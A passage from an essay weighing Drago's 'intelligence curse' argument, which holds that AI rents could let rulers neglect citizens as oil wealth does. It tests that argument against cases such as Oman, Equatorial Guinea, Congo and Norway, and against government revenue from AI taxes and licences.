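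Drago's best evidence is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers with oil money usually keep it for themselves and spend on welfare only when they must to stay in power. The comparison supports his account of rulers' incentives, but it also shows that resource income doesn't determine the result.

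Drago's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker. He cites its $24 trillion in untapped minerals alongside its extreme poverty, but untapped minerals bring a ruler no income, and the country has had decades of war and misrule. He also lists Norway as a state that lives off its resources, yet Norwegians are among the richest people in the world. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and many of the countries now adopting AI are democracies too.

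Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that rising oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing. Drago's version of the curse concerns rulers' incentives, so Frankel's argument doesn't refute it, but it is another reason not to treat the curse as a general law.

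An oilfield stays in one country and its owner can limit supply, while competing companies can sell similar AI models almost anywhere. Drago expects a few laboratories to keep control, and if they don't, there may be much less rent for a government to live on. He also points out a difference that strengthens his argument. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries because their oil will run out or lose its value, but a state living on AI rent would have no such reason.

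The current version of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that better institutions alone would not be stable, because the people who run them would face the same incentives. It recommends spreading technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful, so they keep their bargaining power.

The policies in this section could have a milder version of this problem. A treasury that taxes machine time collects more when lawyers and traders use more of it, and a government that auctions licences earns more if it keeps them scarce. Either could come to depend on revenue from the contests it meant to reduce. Most rich countries are still far from depending on AI companies. According to Drago, corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and 6.5 per cent in the United States.
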